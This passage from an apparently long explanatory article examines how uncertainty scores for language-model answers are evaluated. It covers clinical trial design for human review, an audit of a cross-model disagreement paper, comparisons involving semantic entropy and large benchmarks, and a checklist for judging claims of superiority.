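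Exam questions also don't involve a reviewer. In the first example, nine out of ten referred answers are right, and a doctor who has approved a long run of them may start approving the rest without much thought. Doctors may also check released answers less carefully because the system has let them through. Omar and colleagues warn of this overreliance and call for clinical trials of human review.

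A trial could randomly assign doctors or clinics to work without the model, with the model alone, or with the model and a referral rule. The middle group is necessary because a comparison with no model at all can't show whether the threshold helped. The main outcome should be harmful errors that reach patients, not errors in the model's answers. The trial would also have to record:

- how many answers the system referred, how long each review took and how much care it delayed
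- how often reviewers corrected a wrong answer, and how often they overruled a right one
- how often doctors acted on a wrong answer that the system had released
- all of these by specialty and patient group.

Such a trial would have to be large. If harmful errors affected 1% of cases with the model alone, showing that a referral rule halved them would take about 4,700 cases in each of those two groups, and more if each doctor handled many cases.

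After the trial, people must keep checking a random sample of released answers as well as the referred ones, or nobody will see the errors that the threshold misses. If 0.9% of released answers are wrong, checking 100 a month would find about one error, so it could take many months to notice that the rate had doubled.

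## Judging a published claim of superiority

A claim that one uncertainty score beats the others has several parts, and papers often state only some of them. A reader can start by looking for the rest:

- Which scores did it beat, and did they include simple ones such as perplexity and answer length?
- Which measure did the researchers use, and who or what labelled the answers?
- Which datasets and models did they test, and how many right and wrong answers did each cell contain?
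- What did each score cost in samples, extra models and labelled answers?
- How large was the difference, and what was its interval?

"Our score outperforms existing methods" doesn't specify the datasets, models, labels, number of samples, baselines or size of the improvement. A complete version would be less impressive, but a reader could check it. An invented example is: "Our score had an AUROC 0.03 higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05) than the best baseline, semantic entropy. We tested every score on three sets of trivia questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, with ten samples per score and labels from three LLM judges."

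### Wordings and the evidence they need

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Higher in this cell" | Two AUROCs from the same answers |
| "Better in this cell" | A paired interval that excludes zero, for a comparison chosen in advance or corrected for the number of comparisons |
| "Better than these baselines on these datasets and models" | Tuned baselines with equal resources, audited labels, and an interval for the average difference |
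| "Better for this kind of task" | All of that on several datasets of the kind, including some that played no part in developing the score, and with more than one model family |
| "Better in general" | The same result for many kinds of task and for recent models, from researchers who did not invent the score |

Abstracts have little room for conditions, so they can easily state a result in the fifth wording when it supports only the third. Some papers also claim to explain why a score works, for example that it detects gaps in a model's knowledge. A high AUROC can't establish such an explanation, which requires a control that removes the supposed cause and changes nothing else.

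### A score based on disagreement between models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) proposes using disagreement between models to detect confident errors. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, sampling it again doesn't reveal the error, but other models may answer differently.

Their score compares the target model's samples with each other and with samples from a group of models. Let $S_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity between the target's own samples, and $S_{\text{group}}$ the average similarity between its samples and the group's. Then

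$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - S_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{group}}$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{own}} + U_{\text{cross}} = 1 - S_{\text{group}}$$

The paper calls a model's own inconsistency aleatoric uncertainty and the cross-model term epistemic uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer every time, so that $S_{\text{own}}$ is 1, and the group's answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to it, the model's aleatoric uncertainty is 0, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.7 and the total is 0.7. For a model with $S_{\text{own}}$ = 0.6 and $S_{\text{group}}$ = 0.5, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.4, epistemic uncertainty is 0.1 and the total is 0.5.

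$S_{\text{own}}$ cancels out of the sum, so the total is the average difference between the target model's answers and the group's. The target's own consistency still has some influence because the target is one of the five models in the group.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each took a turn as the target on 100 questions from each of ten datasets. These are AUROCs averaged over the five models:

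| Task | Accuracy of the five models | Own inconsistency | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several texts) | 58–71% | 0.582 | 0.733 | 0.15 |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a text) | 93–97% | 0.659 | 0.800 | 0.14 |
| German–English translation | 91–97% | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.12 |
| News summaries | 12–48% | 0.603 | 0.707 | 0.10 |
| Natural Questions | 37–60% | 0.676 | 0.727 | 0.05 |
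| TriviaQA | 50–65% | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.04 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 42–62% | 0.716 | 0.753 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35–69% | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.03 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 30–45% | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 65–80% | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.02 |

The total has the higher average on all ten tasks, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries if the two scores were equally good and the tasks were independent. The mean gain is 0.074, with a rough 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.11 if we treat the ten tasks as a sample of similar ones. This is good evidence that the total beats a model's own inconsistency, at least for models of this size.

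The gain varies by model and task. The total does better in 42 of the 50 combinations of task and model and worse in eight, five of which involve Llama. For Llama on GSM8K, the AUROC falls from 0.727 to 0.626. Llama's average gain over the ten tasks is 0.02, compared with 0.11 for Mistral. Someone who uses Llama would learn little from the average for all five models.

Two of the three largest gains also come from tasks on which the models made very few mistakes. On CoQA, Mistral's AUROC rises from 0.458 to 0.819, but the model gave only five wrong answers. By the standard-error formula in the previous sections, the 95% interval around 0.819 is about ±0.23.

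The cross-model term does much worse alone than as part of the total. It beats the model's own inconsistency on only three of the ten tasks and is close to chance on several. This follows from the subtraction. When a model's answers vary widely, $S_{\text{own}}$ is low, which reduces $U_{\text{cross}}$ even though the model is visibly unsure. The term is useful for answers that look certain. Among the 5% of answers with the least inconsistency, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

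According to the paper, the total should help most when right answers resemble each other and wrong ones differ, as in translation. The paper attributes the small gain on TruthfulQA to questions with many good answers, where models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Another possible reason is that the models have all learned the same popular falsehoods and so agree on wrong answers.

### Ten samples against ten samples

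The main comparison gives each score ten samples. The score for the target model's own inconsistency uses ten answers from that model, while the total uses two from each of the five models. Although the number of answers is the same, the total has different information to work with because it draws on five companies' training data. Its user also has to store and run five models.

Another of the paper's comparisons shows that extra samples from one model are no substitute for samples from other models. On TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from one model from 5 to 20 increased the average AUROC of own inconsistency from 0.74 to 0.77. The total reached an AUROC of 0.89 with a single sample from each of the five models. This is a useful budget curve of the kind recommended in the section on baselines.

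Running time depends on the hardware. On one graphics processor, drawing ten samples from one model took 244 seconds. Drawing two from each of five models took 392 seconds, because the program had to load each model in turn. With five processors, the five-model version took about 78 seconds. The paper presents this as removing the extra time, but the single-model version would also have finished much sooner on five processors.

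The size of the gain is unstable. In the same TriviaQA comparison, the average gain with ten samples is 0.12, but it is 0.04 in the main results, which use the same five models, dataset and sample budget. Different questions or fresh samples could explain this. The translation results also differ within the paper. Averaging the individual models gives 0.742 and 0.867, as in the table above, while a summary lists 0.315 and 0.384. The total is ahead in both versions, but at least one must contain a mistake or use a different definition.

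### Baselines, labels and intervals

The paper compares the total with 15 other scores on eight of the ten datasets, but only for Mistral, the model that gained most. The total had the highest average AUROC, at 0.718. The next best was 0.639 for closeness centrality, which measures how central an answer's claims are in a network of sampled answers. The total beat closeness centrality on six of the eight datasets, but it beat all 15 other scores on only four. On GSM8K, the total had an AUROC of 0.610, while SelfCheckGPT had 0.770.

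Some of the baselines look weak. P(True) averaged 0.486, slightly worse than chance, and scored 0.519 on TriviaQA. On the same dataset, Cao and colleagues measured 0.832 with Qwen2.5-7B, and Ou and colleagues measured 0.858 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Mistral may be bad at judging its own answers. A comparison on all five models would have shown whether the total's lead depends on this weakness.

A more important gap is that none of the 15 baselines uses a second model. Wang and Zhang describe earlier work that compared a model's answers with those of a separate verifier and found that even a weaker verifier helped. The comparison therefore shows that other models' answers contain useful information, but not that this formula uses it well.

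A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and a smaller Llama was one of the five models tested. The larger model may mark the smaller model's wrong answers as correct when it makes the same errors (see the section on labelling). Those answers would tend to have low total uncertainty, so these labelling mistakes would favour the new score.

Hamidieh and colleagues checked the Llama judge in two ways. GPT-4o disagreed with it on only two of 100 answers, and was right both times. People disagreed with it on fewer than 6 of 100 answers, but all 100 came from Mistral, so we can't tell from this check whether the judge favours Llama. Such a bias is still unlikely to explain the main result, because Llama's gain was the smallest.

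The intervals are too narrow. The researchers repeatedly drew 80% of the questions and recomputed the AUROC. If each draw contains no repeats, any two draws overlap heavily, and the spread is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

times the true standard error. The intervals also describe each score separately, although both scores come from the same questions. A paired bootstrap would solve both problems at almost no cost.

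### Would a vote do as well?

With one sample per model, the total is the average difference between the target's answer and the other models' answers. It works like a vote in which close answers count as partial agreement. Its average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.89 with one sample per model and 0.87 with two, so the target's own variation added nothing there. A plain count of how many of the other four models gave the same answer might therefore do nearly as well, at least for short factual answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

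The other models' vote could also replace the target model's answer instead of only raising doubts about it. Suppose the target model is right on 60 of 100 questions. On 15 of its 40 errors, the other four models agree on the right answer, and on 5 of its right answers, they agree on a wrong one. A system that withholds these 20 answers gives 80, of which 55 are right (69%). A system that adopts the other models' answer in these 20 cases gives all 100, of which 70 are right, so it answers more questions with slightly higher accuracy.

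The real data could look different. Disagreement has the greatest advantage over voting when the other models are also wrong, but in different ways. The total also beat the target's own inconsistency on TriviaQA when the target was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was stronger than any of the models it was compared with. Adopting the weaker models' answers would probably have reduced accuracy there, but their disagreement was still informative. The right test is to compare the error rates of the vote and the total at the same coverage, and Hamidieh and colleagues already have the answers and labels to do it.

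Both methods would fail where the models make the same errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that students on a computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. In a smaller check with three Claude models, at least the two smaller ones picked the same wrong answers as the GPT-4.1 models more often than chance would explain. Ding calls the check exploratory, and these were multiple-choice questions, which leave few ways to be wrong. Still, the finding shows that models from different companies can't be assumed to make independent errors.

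### How the claim grew in the retelling

The paper's abstract is fairly careful. It compares the total with own inconsistency and specifies the number of models and tasks. The conclusion makes a broader claim about methods based on self-consistency across a wide range of models and datasets, although the comparison with 15 other scores covers only one model.

MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* goes further. It reports that the total "consistently outperformed other measures", without mentioning that the other measures beat it on half of the datasets in the Mistral comparison, or that the main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A researcher's example in the article names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The paper tested two commercial models, on one set of factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53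 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not far above chance.

The article also mentions that the total often needed fewer queries and could save energy. The TriviaQA budget curve supports the claim about queries, but the claim about energy doesn't account for the energy used to keep several models running. The article does include the main limitation, that the method may do worse on open-ended tasks.

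*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a later paper on the same idea, states the finding in one sentence of its related-work review, saying that disagreement among models of similar size captures uncertainty that self-consistency misses. Such brevity is normal in a review of related work, but the sentence doesn't tell readers how large the effect is.

The practical benefit is smaller than any of these wordings suggest. If a system withholds the 20% of answers with the highest scores, using the total instead of own inconsistency makes the remaining answers about 0.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Accuracy improves by 3 points on HotpotQA but drops by 2 points on TruthfulQA. The area under the risk-coverage curve improves on all ten tasks, probably because the total moves confident errors out of the lowest scores. The method should therefore help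 most in a system that answers only when it is very sure.

Despite these problems, the study has strengths. It reports results for every model and task separately, including those where its method did worse, which made most of this audit possible. It also tests a second similarity measure, which showed a larger gain, and varies the number of samples and the size of the models. A fair version of its claim would be that comparing answers across five small open models ranks errors better than resampling one of them, by about 0.07 in AUROC on average, with much less benefit for some models and tasks.

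### The record of semantic entropy

Semantic entropy has existed long enough for other researchers to test it. Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature* evaluated it on five question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled the sentence-length answers. The average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, and about 0.69 to 0.70 for entropy without grouping by meaning, P(True) and a trained probe. These results support the third wording in the table, that semantic entropy is better than these baselines on these datasets and models.

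Aichberger and colleagues pointed out that the baselines did not include the probability of a single answer. Later results for semantic entropy depend heavily on which other scores it is compared with. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it ranked first of nine scores for Mistral on Natural Questions when an LLM judged the answers. It also did best overall in Testoni and Calixto's clinical tests, but McCabe and colleagues ranked it between seventh and eleventh out of 11.

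Four other comparisons, all from 2026, give it lower places:

| Comparison | Setting | Semantic entropy | Some scores that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | Four models, three sets of open questions | 0.761 | SelfCheckGPT 0.783, degree matrix 0.782 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA, answers without reasoning | 0.753 | P(True) 0.858, sequence probability 0.847 |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Mistral-7B, eight datasets | 0.584 | Kernel language entropy 0.634, own inconsistency 0.617 |
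| *OpenHalDet* | Four models, eight question sets | 0.587–0.660, depending on the model | Perplexity 0.666–0.760 |

The *OpenHalDet* benchmark comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2026).

These results don't refute the original paper, because none of them uses the same models, prompts and datasets, and newer scores could build on its idea. Kernel language entropy, for example, replaces the strict grouping of answers with degrees of similarity. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, semantic entropy ranks tenth among 11 sampling scores, but is only 0.022 behind the first.

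Test settings can change a method's score substantially even when the dataset and model size stay the same. On TriviaQA with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.753 when Ou and colleagues asked only for an answer, and 0.810 when Wang and Zhang used an instruction-tuned version and let it reason first. A new paper that reports 0.60 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA should therefore explain why that figure is so low before claiming that its own method is better.

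Semantic entropy remains a standard baseline and a reasonable choice when only text is available. The evidence no longer supports calling it the best score in general. Perplexity beats it in some comparisons, so the extra samples that semantic entropy requires are sometimes wasted.

### What the large comparisons found

Comparisons by people who didn't invent the leading score are the best evidence for a broad claim, but their designs still favour some scores.

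None of the 24 scores that Wang and Zhang tested won everywhere. Their four models included DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. On the three sets of open questions, the best averages came from scores that combined stated confidence with repeated questioning:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SteerConf (asks under prompts that urge more or less caution, and combines average confidence, its stability and agreement between answers) | 0.826 |
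| Confidence spread over several candidate answers, averaged over five samples | 0.825 |
| DiNCo (compares confidence in the answer with confidence in its rivals, and adds agreement between samples) | 0.817 |
| SelfCheckGPT, the best score based only on comparing samples | 0.783 |
| Confidence spread over several candidates, one reply | 0.771 |
| Confidence in one answer after reasoning, one reply | 0.722 |

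The first two scores in the table are level, but the one with the best average loses by a wide margin in some cases. For GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, SteerConf had 0.773 and the second score in the table had 0.863.

The families in this table also weren't tested on the same answers. The sampling scores all used one shared set, but the methods that ask the model for its confidence produced their own answers, and some picked the answer with the highest confidence. The AUROCs therefore come from somewhat different sets of errors, though the effect may be small, since average accuracy stayed between about 69% and 72%. Among the sampling scores, which avoid this problem, those based on whether answers support or contradict each other mostly did better than those that compare embeddings, probably because two answers with different dates can have very similar embeddings.

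In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The detectors include scores based on token probabilities or internal activations, and the tasks include question answering, code, multiple-choice reading questions in different languages, and calls to software tools. Trained probes reached the highest AUROCs. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on activations, scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering and 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls. But scores that need no training sometimes did better. On code from the smallest Llama model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.732 for SAPLMA.

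Stated confidence did badly, averaging 0.58 for that model, although it was part of the best scores in Wang and Zhang's test. The studies' designs explain much of this difference. Li and colleagues used a single statement of confidence, mostly from weaker models, while Wang and Zhang's leading methods asked the model repeatedly or made it weigh several candidates. Wang and Zhang's plain single-reply version was also among the weakest methods they tried.

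The probes led, but Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset, so the results don't show how well the probes would do on new kinds of question. Averages for whole families of scores are also hard to interpret. For the smallest Llama model, scores that use activations averaged 0.659 and scores that use token probabilities averaged 0.665. But the activation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.755, so leaving out one bad probe would change which family ranked first.

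There are two other reasons for caution. GPT-4o-mini labelled everything, including code, for which unit tests would have given exact labels. Also, none of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, although about 50 are between 0.50 and 0.53. Useless scores should have AUROCs below 0.50 about half the time. Most likely, the evaluation reversed scores that pointed the wrong way (see the warning in the section on baselines). This would hardly affect the results of the best methods.

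Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues addressed the lack of common tests more directly in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025). They put about 30 scores into one software package and tested them on eleven datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and, in four languages, checking the individual claims in a long answer. They note that simple scores from token probabilities often do about as well as ones that need far more computation, which fits the results for perplexity and sequence probability above.

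Checking individual claims in a long answer, such as a biography or a medical summary, needs different scores, so a score that performs best on short answers may not apply. Repeated samples of a long answer may not contain the same claims, so there is often nothing to compare. Token probabilities still work, because software can add them up over the words of one claim.

Shared software makes baselines easier to reproduce, but doesn't guarantee that they suit a new test. Hamidieh and colleagues took many of their baselines from LM-Polygraph, yet their P(True) baseline performed worse than chance. Vashurin and colleagues mention that the original evidence that P(True) outperforms sequence probability came from models with at least 70 billion parameters, so a weak result on a 7-billion-parameter model is not very surprising.

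Ou and colleagues named two scores as the best overall, the degree matrix and a related score that estimates the number of distinct meanings. They ranked the scores by their average place on seven measures, which include calibration as well as discrimination. But for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the degree matrix had an AUROC of 0.757, about 0.1 below P(True). A score ranked best overall can therefore be much worse than another on the measure a particular reader needs.

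These comparisons support trying a probe first when activations and labelled answers from the intended use are available. With token probabilities but no labels, they support testing sequence probability, perplexity and P(True) before any sampling score. When only text is available, repeated or comparative questions about confidence have the best recent results, followed by checks for contradictions between samples.

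### A checklist for readers and reviewers

1. **Complete the claim.** Write one sentence with the baselines, measure, labeller, datasets, models, cost, difference and interval. Treat any part you can't find as untested.
2. **Count the rarer class.** Find the number of right and wrong answers in each cell. With fewer than about 30 of either, expect errors of ±0.10 or more in a single AUROC.
3. **Check the labels.** Look for a human audit that includes many answers marked wrong, and for results with a second judge from another model family.
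4. **Look for the missing baseline.** Length, perplexity, sequence probability and P(True) should be there if access allows. If the new score uses labels or other models, at least one baseline should use them too.
5. **Compare the baselines with other papers.** If a known score does unusually badly, look for a difference in prompts, samples or temperature before crediting the new one.
6. **Price both sides.** Compare tokens, models in memory and labelled examples as well as the number of samples.
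7. **Ask who saw the test questions.** Settings and the direction of each score should come from the definition or from separate data. A large table with no AUROC below 0.50 is suspicious.
8. **Rule out shortcuts.** For a trained score, look for a question-only baseline, a split by question and a test on a dataset left out of training.
9. **Find the paired interval.** It should describe the difference from the strongest baseline. Check what the researchers resampled, and whether they drew with repeats.
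10. **Recount the wins.** Do it by dataset and by model, and see whether the lead survives without the most favourable one.
11. **Convert the gain into errors.** Compare error rates at a coverage you would accept. If the score uses several models, compare it with a vote among them.
12. **Look for an outside test.** Prefer one on current models, by people with no stake in the score.
13. **Match the wording to the evidence.** Use the table at the start of this section, and ask for a weaker wording if the abstract goes further than the results.
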